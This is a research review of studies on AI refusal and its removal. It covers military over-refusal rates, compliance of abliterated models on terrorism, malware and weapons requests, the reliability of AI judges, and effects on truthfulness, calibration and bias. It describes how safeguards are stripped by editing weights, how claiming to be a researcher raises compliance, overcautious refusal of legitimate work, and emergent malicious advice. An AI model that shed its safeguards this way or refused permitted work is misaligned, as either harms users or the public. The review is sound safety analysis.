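Soldiers have professional reasons to ask about weapons, violence and terrorist tactics. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse such questions. The researchers asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, for realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe, and the veterans wrote 221.

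The researchers put the questions to 31 general-purpose models and three military ones. They searched each response for typical refusal phrases and used another model to classify any response containing one as a refusal, an evasion or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. They had first tried using the classifying model alone, but the violent subject matter triggered its safety training, and it mislabelled many full answers as refusals or evasions.

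The general-purpose models differed greatly. The table shows selected results, with EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at the bottom.

| Model | Answered | Evaded | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.4% | 2.6% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 1.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.5% | 6.8% | 64.6% |
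| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, original | 3.0% | 0.3% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, abliterated | 69.5% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

The remaining responses were blank or said that the model lacked the information. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 12.8% of all responses were blank. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blank responses to filters outside the model, which a provider could presumably switch off for a military customer.

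These results are good evidence that ordinary models refuse legitimate military work, but they do not measure how often a soldier would meet a refusal in a normal day, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes the military models in the study, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have not published the 221 questions, so outsiders cannot judge which of them a public chatbot ought to answer. A refusal that obstructs a soldier might be reasonable when the same question comes from an anonymous member of the public.

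Abliteration raised EdgeRunner 20B's answer rate by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%. Stronger editing raised the answer rate to 93% but lowered those scores by 14%. The unmodified DeepSeek R1 answered almost as many of the questions as the mildly edited EdgeRunner 20B. EdgeRunner Medium, a military model the company fine-tuned from a Mistral model, also reached 63.7% without abliteration. An army that wants fewer refusals can therefore get much of the benefit by starting with a more permissive model.

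FitzGerald and colleagues regard abliteration as a stopgap. They want developers to train military models from the start without the refusals that obstruct soldiers, while keeping safeguards against harms such as harassment and the disclosure of personal information. They also want strong security around these models, even those trained only on unclassified material. Their argument for removing refusals therefore applies to closed military systems and does not support publishing uncensored weights.

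## Tests of whether uncensored models answer harmful requests

Most counts of uncensored models rely on labels that uploaders chose. To test whether a model has actually stopped refusing, researchers send it a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. In one such test, edited models answered 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for unedited models. In another, the figures were 98% and 6%.

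### How a prompt test works

Researchers write a set of harmful requests or use a published one. They send each request to the model, normally in a fresh conversation, and save the response. A judge then labels each response as a refusal or as help. The judge can be a person, another AI model with written instructions, or a program that searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The compliance rate is the share of requests that the judge counts as answered, so 88 out of 110 would be 80%.

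A high compliance rate shows that a model will usually attempt to answer harmful requests, but not that its answers are correct, that they go beyond what a web search would find, or that anyone could put them into practice. Measuring how removing a model's refusals affects its accuracy takes a different kind of test.

### The Drexel test

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 edited models and five originals on 50 requests. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, and the author revised them by hand. The author avoided well-known public test sets because people who fine-tune models to stop refusing may have trained on those requests, which would inflate the results.

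GPT-5 sorted the responses into six categories. The study counted full and partial help as compliance and nonsense as non-compliance. The edited models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the originals. Only about 3% of the edited models' responses were errors or nonsense.

Compliance varied a lot around the averages. One of the originals, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's output, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four complied with 18% or less. Only three of the five originals had a directly edited copy among the 20. The gap of 61 percentage points is therefore mostly a comparison between different models and only partly a measure of how editing changes a given model.

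Results also varied with the type of request. The original models answered almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, on subjects such as drugs and phishing, while the edited models answered more than 75%. The increase was smallest for requests for biased or stereotyped content. According to the study, this may be because people who uncensor models by fine-tuning care less about such content and leave it out of their training examples.

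Nearly half of the requests concern Chinese regulations, and some would be lawful in most other countries, such as a request for a poem supporting Tibetan independence or Taiwanese sovereignty. Original models, including some from Chinese developers, answered many of these. The 19.2% figure therefore mixes political speech with serious crime and is a poor guide to how often an original model helps a criminal.

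The study found no systematic relation between a model's size and its compliance rate. A model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, and one compressed to 5 bits per weight ranked second. The most compliant model, a merge, gave full answers to nearly every request. Models that had been abliterated and then fine-tuned further also scored near the top. The author concludes that technique matters more than size. This is plausible, but the 20 models differed in developer, size, compression and editing method, so the test cannot separate their effects.

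The selection method also skewed the sample towards large models. The tested models had roughly 14 to 70 billion parameters, while the most common size in the same study's survey was about 8 billion.

### The Alice test

Orr tested five models from Google, Mistral, NVIDIA, Meta and Alibaba, two of that smaller size and three larger. Orr abliterated each one with the same free program on its default settings, then put 110 requests to both the original and the edited copy to compare them. The requests were blunt, with no fictional story or claim to be doing research, and covered biological weapons, chemical weapons, malware, phishing, violent extremism and the sexual exploitation of children.

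| Model | Parameters | Original answered | Edited copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 30 billion | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 12 billion | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 4.5% | 99.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 10.0% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8 billion | 10.9% | 96.4% |
| All five | | 5.8% | 98.0% |
| Dolphin 3.0 (control) | 8 billion | 57.3% | 97.3% |

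This test compares each edited copy with its own original, so it is much better evidence of the effect of editing than the Drexel averages. How firmly a model refused before the edit made no visible difference. Nemotron refused all 110 requests before the edit and answered all 110 after it. Alice sells AI safety services, so it has an interest in showing that models' built-in refusals are not enough, but the effect is so large that this interest is unlikely to explain it.

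The control, Dolphin, is a version of Llama 3.1 that others had already fine-tuned to remove its safety restrictions. It still refused 42.7% of the requests until Orr abliterated it as well.

After the edit, the six models together answered every request about phishing, chemical weapons and malware, 99% of those about biological weapons, 94% of those about extremism and 90% of those about child exploitation. Orr attributes the remaining failures to models misreading the request or writing a toned-down version, rather than to surviving refusals. The results by subject before the edit are less useful because 63 of the 95 answers came from Dolphin, which was already uncensored. The 27% for malware, for example, largely reflects Dolphin's answers.

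Orr's scoring was stricter than Drexel's because it counted partial answers as refusals. Malware answers had to contain functional code, and phishing answers had to contain a ready-to-use web page. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, labelled the responses, and a person checked them. Orr capped each response at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so Claude could see only the beginning of a long program. Orr notes that the test measured whether models complied, not whether their output was correct or useful.

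Many of the edited models' answers began with a warning that the requested content was dangerous, then provided it. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

Orr's result was 18 points higher than Drexel's, even though stricter scoring should have lowered it. This is probably partly because Orr made all the edited copies with a single recent program, while the Drexel study tested models that people had edited with many methods and uploaded over several years. Drexel's requests also included many about bias, where editing had the least effect. Orr's 98% is therefore a fair estimate of what the program does to a mid-sized model, and Drexel's 80% is closer to what a person would get by downloading an existing uncensored model in 2025.

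### How much unedited models already differ

Original models vary so widely in what they refuse that an edited copy's compliance rate means little without the original's rate on the same requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 unedited open-weight models, measuring how often each produced harmful content in response to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The table gives some of the results on OR-Bench, a public set of requests that includes many that sound dangerous but are harmless.

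| Model | Harmful content in response to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.8% | less than 0.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

How often a model refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often it produced harmful content, with a correlation of −0.03 across the models. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests but produced harmful content for more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures. A developer can therefore make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse many harmless ones, which weakens the argument that users must choose between an over-cautious model and an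 uncensored one.

The choice of test set affects results as much as the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1-7B produced harmful content for 29.7% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, 12.4% in a second set and 0.2% in a third, which consists of hate speech about particular groups. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), another study of open-weight models, found similar variation between subjects. Models complied with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking, 25.0% about election offences, 69.7% about scientific fraud and 85.7% about surveillance. Removing refusals could raise the surveillance figure by at most about 14 percentage points.

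### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, built a test based on the kinds of help terrorists might want from AI. It published a pilot in July 2026 and a much larger second edition in October. The pilot put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, according to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). That is about 90 prompts per model if they were spread evenly. The prompts were in English and covered 26 of the 151 types of misuse on the organisation's list.

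Each prompt was a single question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Adam Hadley, the organisation's head, told the British radio station LBC that this made the results a "best case scenario" (*AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*). A determined user would rephrase the question or keep pressing.

The two abliterated models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% were "hedged compliance", the organisation's term for responses that open with a refusal or warning and then supply the content. About a third of all responses gave what it calls "usable uplift", meaning more help than a web search would easily provide.

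Comparing answers with search results tests whether the model provided anything new, which the Drexel and Alice tests do not measure. But this use of "uplift" is narrower than the usual one. The benchmark compared texts with each other, and nobody in the pilot tried to carry out a task with or without a model's help, so the results cannot show how much better a would-be attacker would do with that help.

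Tech Against Terrorism also gave each model a safety score out of 100, weighted by how serious the help in its responses was. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) explains that a model with a high refusal rate can still score badly if the few answers it gives are dangerous. LBC reports that Anthropic's Claude scored 98, with a full-refusal rate of 89%, followed by Google's Gemini with 90, OpenAI's ChatGPT with 86 and xAI's Grok with 83. The two abliterated models and two Mistral models came last. The comparison favours Claude because the testers used a more advanced paid version of it, but the lightest consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

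The unedited models' compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same request as research. Someone willing to lie can therefore get part of what an uncensored model offers without editing anything. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms.

LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation wrote 627 requests for the second edition and tested 162 models, ranking 134 of them. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or if its safety score is below 90. About three in five models failed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer,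 another 51 gave useful advice, and only two, both Anthropic's, provisionally passed.

All 13 abliterated models in the second edition failed. The scores are more informative than the failures, because many unedited models also failed and a model can fail on one answer out of 627. CBS News reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 after. The same original model answered 10.9% of Orr's requests, while its edited copy answered 96.4%. Two organisations using different requests and scoring therefore found the same reversal in this model.

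Users' stated purpose affected the results in the second edition too. According to The National, users who said they were terrorists got a usable response in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers. Hadley said that a model that treats the two differently "has been made polite" rather than safe. That is a little unfair to the developers, because some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, although a model cannot check.

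Thirteen models are also a small sample. More than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertised uncensored models in late September 2026, according to a Tech Against Terrorism count cited by CBS News. The organisation's report acknowledges that the test records the information a model provides but cannot show whether anyone would manage to use it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it tested. LBC reports that a self-described Nazi had removed a model's safeguards and was selling access to it, and that the model answered questions about explosives and biological toxins.

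Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to back independent tests, including its own, and offers its benchmarking to AI companies, so it benefits if people take the problem seriously. However, its findings on edited models agree with those of researchers who have no connection to it.

### How the judge changes the result

Searching responses for stock refusal phrases takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it counts hedged compliance as refusal because it detects the apology and not the help that follows. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, this method could have counted up to 72% of responses as refusals instead of 57%. It can also count a change of subject or nonsense as help, since neither contains an apology.

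Two judges can differ widely on the same answers. Suppose a model responds to ten harmful requests. One judge searches the responses for stock phrases, and the other reads each response in full and decides whether it gives real help.

| Answers | What they contain | Phrase search | Full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a plain refusal | refused | refused |
| 3 | an apology, then the content requested | refused | complied |
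| 3 | the content requested, with no apology | complied | complied |
| 1 | a change of subject, with no stock phrase | complied | refused |
| 1 | nonsense | complied | refused |
| **Compliance rate** | | **50%** | **60%** |

The judges agree on only five of the ten answers, even though the two rates are similar. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which adjusts for chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The first judge finds compliance in five of the ten answers and the second in six. By chance, they would both find compliance in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases and both find a refusal in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so *e* is 0.50. The observed agreement is also 0.50, so κ is 0.

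The compliance rate also depends on the rule for partial answers. If two of the six answers that the second judge counted as help contained only part of what the user wanted, the rate would still be 60% under Drexel's rule but 40% under Orr's. The same ten answers can therefore produce a compliance rate of 40%, 50% or 60%.

Most recent tests use an AI model as the judge, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the results. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared five AI judges with hand labels for 300 responses.

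| AI judge | Same verdict on whether the model complied | Same category out of six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 57.3% |

The study used GPT-5's labels for its published results. With Llama as the judge, nearly a third of the yes-or-no verdicts would have differed from the author's. But the author was the only human labeler, so the table measures how closely each judge matched one person's reading of the categories, which someone else might have applied differently.

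People seem to agree more on whether a model complied with a request than on whether its response gave meaningful help, which takes more judgement to decide. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, two authors labelled 100 responses and agreed every time on whether the model had complied. An AI judge matched the final human labels on 95 of them. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters agreed 89.0% of the time (κ = 0.80) on whether a response gave meaningful help towards the harmful request.

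The second study also compared four AI judges with the raters' consensus and found κ values from 0.74 to 0.94. The strictest judge, a Google safety classifier called ShieldGemma, missed ten responses that the human raters counted as compliance. A test using it would make edited models look safer than people would judge them to be.

AI judges agree fairly well on whether a model complied but much less on how harmful its answer was. In *Unpredictable Safety*, two judges reached the same yes-or-no verdict on 94.9% of responses (κ = 0.90) but gave the same harm score to only 63.0%, though their scores rarely differed by more than one point. One of the two judges was Llama 3.3 70B, which did worst in the Drexel comparison, so a judge's reliability depends on its instructions and the responses it scores as well as on the model.

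Al Hasan and Biswas found a sharper split between their two judges. The judges ranked the 21 models almost identically on refusals of harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. One judge found that Llama 3.1 8B had produced harmful content in 0.11% of cases, and the other found 1.12%. The judges disagreed mainly about answers with disclaimers or indirect help, which edited models often write, according to Orr's evidence.

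One of the authors then read 50 responses on which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and agreed with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. If the judges had disagreed on all 50, these counts could not add up to more than 50. Either the sample included responses on which the judges agreed or one of the counts is wrong, so this check is weak support for preferring the first judge.

Differences between judges are very unlikely to explain a rise in compliance from 6% to 98% in the same five models, particularly as a person checked the labels. But they could easily explain a ten-point gap between two edited models in different studies. Ranking uncensored models by compliance rate is therefore meaningful only if the same judge, with the same instructions, scored them all on the same requests.

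## Comparisons of accuracy, confidence and bias before and after refusal removal

Removing refusals can lead to more false answers in two ways. The edit may damage the model and make it less accurate, or the model may be as accurate as before but answer questions it used to decline. For example, suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hard medical questions and gets 60% of the others right. It gives 24 wrong answers. An edited copy that answers all 100 with the same accuracy gives 40 wrong answers.

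Researchers ask an original model and its edited copy the same questions, most of them harmless, to distinguish damage to the model from a change in how often it refuses. They have found that abliteration damages most models slightly and some models more. One kind of harmful retraining did a great deal of damage.

### Two tests of hallucination

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) edited six Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Three were ordinary chat models, and three were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. He abliterated one copy of each model and retrained another on 5,000 examples, of which 2% paired a harmful request in jailbreak wording with a helpful answer and 98% were harmless passages from books. Neither method was clearly better at removing refusals, since each did better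 on three models.

The first test, TruthfulQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions in fields such as health, law and politics. A model that learned a myth in pretraining may choose it. Halloran used the share of wrong choices as the hallucination rate.

The second test, TofuEval, measures whether a model's summaries are faithful to the source text. The model reads a city council discussion of 800 to 1,200 words and summarises what people said about one topic. Each model wrote 450 summaries, and GPT-4o checked them against the transcripts. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contradicted the transcript or added information that was not in it.

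| Model | TruthfulQA: original | Retrained | Abliterated | TofuEval: original | Retrained | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47.2% | 60.4% | 48.1% | 34.0% | 67.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8% | 64.0% | 56.6% | 54.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6% | 59.8% | 54.1% | 30.7% | 78.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 51.8% | 59.6% | 54.6% | 38.7% | 69.3% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 58.7% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 25.3% | 91.3% | 22.7% |
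| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 54.7% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| **Average change, in points** | | **+8.9** | **+3.6** | | **+41.2** | **−1.7** |

Abliteration raised the error rate on TruthfulQA in all six models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. It had no consistent effect on the summaries, which improved by 1.7 points on average only because of Llama 3.1 8B. The other five models got worse by 0.3 points on average.

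The retrained models did much worse, but the harmful examples may not be the cause. Halloran reports no results for a copy retrained only on the book passages, and training on thousands of these passages five times over may by itself have made the models bad at summarising. He also retrained the abliterated copies on 243,000 ordinary examples of instructions followed well. This restored many of their refusals without a significant rise in hallucination, so retraining does not always do this damage. However, that run used different text and a learning rate 50 times lower (the learning rate sets how far each example moves the weights). The 41.2 points therefore measure the effect of one way of fine-tuning away refusals, and others may do less harm.

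### General ability

Seven further tests covered school science, common sense, general knowledge and how well models follow instructions. The retrained models' scores fell by 13.4% on average and the abliterated models' by 2.2%. The largest losses were on the test of following instructions, such as a request for a minimum number of words. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.9 on this test before editing, 30.9 after retraining and 80.3 after abliteration. Halloran considers abliteration the more dangerous method because it leaves a model competent, including at helping with attacks.

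The average combines different results for chat and reasoning models. The three chat models lost no more than 0.6% after abliteration, but two of the reasoning models lost over 5%. An edit can harm a model without removing many of its refusals. One of those two reasoning models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, still refused 70.6% of harmful requests after the edit, compared with 81.2% before.

### Truthfulness under stronger edits

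FitzGerald and colleagues tested 24 abliterated versions of their military model, from barely edited to heavily edited, so their results show how the damage grows with the strength of the edit. The table shows five of these versions. The changes are relative to the original model's score, so a 13% fall would take a score of 50 to 43.5.

| Military questions answered | TruthfulQA | Average of seven general tests |
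|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | −0.3% | −0.4% |
| 29.6% | −6.9% | −0.8% |
| 69.5% | −13.0% | −2.3% |
| 93.1% | −17.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (heaviest edit) | −21.8% | −10.3% |

The five lightest edits barely reduced refusals and changed the TruthfulQA score by less than 2% either way. The score fell as soon as refusals did, but school arithmetic scores did not change significantly at any edit strength. This pattern suggests that the truthfulness score depends on something the edit targets, and that it fell not only because of general damage to the model. Arditi and colleagues also found truthfulness to be the exception when they abliterated models in 2024.

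The researchers read cases that the original model got right and a heavily edited version got wrong. They found no major pattern. The edited version reasoned at the same length but made more mistakes.

They also tested a publicly available abliterated copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B. Its score was 17.1% lower than the original's on TruthfulQA, 27.8% lower on very hard science questions, and 12.3% lower on average. The program that made the copy estimates damage by measuring how far the edit shifts the model's word predictions, with 0 meaning no change. The Gemma copy's shift was only 0.10, which suggested little damage. The military model that answered 69.5% of the questions had a larger shift, 0.43, but lost just 2.3% on average. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of newer models, measures both the shift, on 350 harmless prompts, and the scores on five tests of ability.

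### A possible link between truthfulness and refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse experiment in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, making a model more truthful and then measuring its refusals. They trained a small addition to Llama 3 8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and used it to find a direction for hallucination in the model's internal state. They then pushed that state in the opposite direction.

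A moderate push raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 14.4% to 20.2% and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test set from 0.8% to 27.9%. The strongest push raised them to 26.1% and 74.8%. The starting accuracy is low because the scoring method differs from Halloran's. The researchers also found that some attention heads, the components that carry information between words, contributed to both refusals and false answers.

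This is evidence that refusal and truthfulness share some components, at least in one model, but it does not explain why abliteration lowers truthfulness. If the shared components supported both, making the model more truthful should have strengthened its refusals, but it weakened them. A strong push in almost any direction might disrupt refusals. The results in the table do not rule this out, because the only push towards hallucination was weak and left refusals intact.

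### Calibration

A wrong answer does less harm if the model indicates that the answer may be wrong. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident, about nine in ten of its answers are correct.

Suppose an edited model gives the same answers as the original to 100 questions but with more confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
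|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| Original | 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |
| Edited | 90% | 100 | 69 (69%) | 21 points |

Researchers often summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error, which is their average weighted by the number of answers in each group. This is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09 for the original model and 0.21 for the edited one. Both models are right 69% of the time, so a test of accuracy would find no difference. But someone using the original could catch 16 of the 31 errors by checking the 40 less confident answers, while the edited model's confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check.

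Researchers can read a model's confidence from a number in its answer or compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. A model's confidence may be high by one measure and low by the other.

### Stock-market judgements by edited models

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) studied stated confidence in Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters), Qwen3 (30 billion) and abliterated copies of both made by one person. Fafuła, an independent researcher who runs a simulated investment fund, cast each model as the fund's research director, gave it analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate, and asked whether a share would rise or fall. The four models made 21,600 judgements, covering 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each judgement.

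The original models never refused the task, so there were no refusals to remove. Weekly share prices are also nearly unpredictable. A consistent difference between an original and its edited copy therefore reflects a tendency rather than better knowledge.

| Effect of abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | up 12.2 points | up 7.4 points |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
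| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | down 0.008 | up 0.109 |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result, because Fafuła recorded the prediction before collecting the data. It appeared in weeks when the market fell as well as when it rose. The result on doubt is weaker, because it depends on counting certain words in a sentence where each model had to admit a weakness in its own decision. Fafuła had planned to choose those words before the run but chose them afterward.

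The same kind of edit can affect calibration differently in different models. The original Qwen3 almost always stated a confidence above 0.60, yet its predictions were no better than chance. The edited copy was no better at predicting and even more confident, so its calibration was worse. Gemma's confidence fell very slightly, which may have slightly improved its calibration. The fall also had little effect on what the model did, since repeated attempts produced the same verdict more than 90% of the time in all four models.

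The paper is one researcher's draft and covers only a single task in Polish and one person's edits. Fafuła accepts that the optimism may be part of a more general positivity. The study also provides little evidence about truthfulness, because nobody could have known the right answers in advance.

### File errors that imitated an effect

In an earlier trial by Fafuła, the model's low-confidence judgements disappeared after the edit. But the original and edited copies had been compressed with different programs, and the trial also used a modified chat template, a file that formats the instructions and the user's message for the model. When he repeated the work with uncompressed files, the share of Gemma's judgements with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30% after the edit.

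The edited Gemma in the new run came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła found the error by checking the exact text that reached each model. He discarded all of the edited model's judgements and collected them again using the original model's template.

Researchers who study downloaded copies without this check can mistake the effects of a faulty file for those of refusal removal. Halloran avoided much of this risk by editing the models himself. But ordinary users get the uploader's files, including any faults, so their copies may work worse than a controlled comparison suggests.

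### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fafuła likens these side effects to a finding by Betley and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on a narrow harmful task, writing insecure code without telling the user, and the models also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

This finding is most relevant to uncensored models made by fine-tuning on harmful answers. Such training might teach a model to be harmful when nobody has asked for harm, which is worse than complying with harmful requests. Halloran's retrained models had roughly this kind of training, but he measured their mistakes and their help with attacks, not whether they volunteered malicious advice. Abliteration doesn't require training on harmful answers, so the finding does not directly apply to it. Optimism about share prices is also very different from malice, and the two results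 are similar only in that a narrow change to a model altered its behaviour elsewhere.

### Confident errors in ordinary chat models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced many confident errors to the ordinary training that turns a base model into a chat model. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and the chat models derived from them, computed confidence from word probabilities, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. Their finding means that an uncensored model's confident errors need not come from the removal of its refusals.

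| Model | Confident errors: base | Chat | Calibration error: base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

The chat models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models, most often about obscure subjects. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question the chat models had confidently answered wrong, the models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

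Part of the proposed explanation is that direct preference optimisation can make a model more certain even when it doesn't know the relevant fact. For each pair of a better and a worse answer, the method minimises the loss −ln σ(βΔ). Here Δ measures how far training has raised the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is always negative, so increasing Δ always lowers the loss.

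The slope gets smaller as the gap widens, so the argument does not establish how far the gap widens in practice. Huang and colleagues tested this by capping the gap. With Mistral 7B, the cap prevented 35.3% of confident errors after eight passes through the training data, but only 2.4% after one. Unlimited widening therefore seems to matter mainly when training is long.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format, rather than the weights, caused the errors. Chat models given the same bare prompts as base models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 108 as a chat model with bare prompts and 637 as a chat model in the normal format. The weights alone account for 90 of the 619 additional errors in Llama 3 8B and about half of those in Mistral 7B. These counts do not support the paper's conclusion that the weights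 account for most of the increase.

This hardly matters for an uncensored chat model, which normally keeps the chat format and nearly all of the trained weights. It probably keeps the original model's overconfidence too, although the study did not test any uncensored models. If so, a confident false answer counts as evidence against removing refusals only if the original model does better on the same question.

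### Social prejudice

The edit may also leave a model's biases in place while removing the refusals that had hidden them. For *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,800 questions in which a model must pick one of ten groups, for example the nationality most likely to produce a healthcare fraudster. Most of the models usually refused. The researchers then suppressed the refusal direction while the models were running, which works much like abliteration but does not change the weights. The share of questions with a valid answer rose from 13% to 94% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 18% to 99% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

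An unbiased model would choose each group about 10% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose "Black" about 56% of the time when asked which prisoner was likely to reoffend, and "American" about 91% of the time when asked who would be a strong job candidate. The Qwen model disproportionately linked Muslims to terrorism.

Several checks suggest that suppressing refusals did not create these preferences. The prompts used to find the refusal direction did not mention social groups, and directions calculated from different samples of prompts led to similar answers. Two runs of a jailbreak, by contrast, produced different biases.

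Llama 3.1 8B's results on BBQ, a standard test of stereotypes, also hardly changed. Its score for bias about appearance, where higher means more biased, moved from 15.51 to 15.13. BBQ lets a model answer that it cannot tell, and the altered model declined to answer 69% of the ambiguous questions in this way, compared with 73% before. When the researchers removed that option, the original model still declined 69% of the questions, but the altered model declined only 37% and its answers were more biased. A model with its refusals removed can therefore look as fair as the original on a standard test and still give prejudiced answers to loaded questions.

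*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) supports the view that abstaining hides models' preferences without changing them. When models could decline to choose between groups, the preferences in the choices they did make closely matched those they showed when they had to answer.

Removing the refusal is a loss even if the prejudice was already there, because nationality is no basis for predicting fraud and the model was right to decline. But the experiment probably overstates how often one edited copy would answer, because the researchers tried up to 20 ways of suppressing refusals on each question and counted a success if any of them worked.

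Refusals also complicate comparisons of bias scores. According to *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), some bias audits record refusals separately, while others drop them before scoring. Suppose an original model refuses nine of ten loaded questions and its edited copy answers them all. An audit that drops refusals would compare one answer with ten, and any difference in their scores could come entirely from the nine extra questions.

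### Political slant

Political slant seems to come at least partly from chat training. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models were close to neutral, though with wide margins of error, and that their chat versions were further left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voting guide, to compare models' opinions with the positions of German parties. The models agreed most with left-leaning parties, and larger models did so more strongly. *Only a Little to the Left*, however, found no large effect of size among open chat models.

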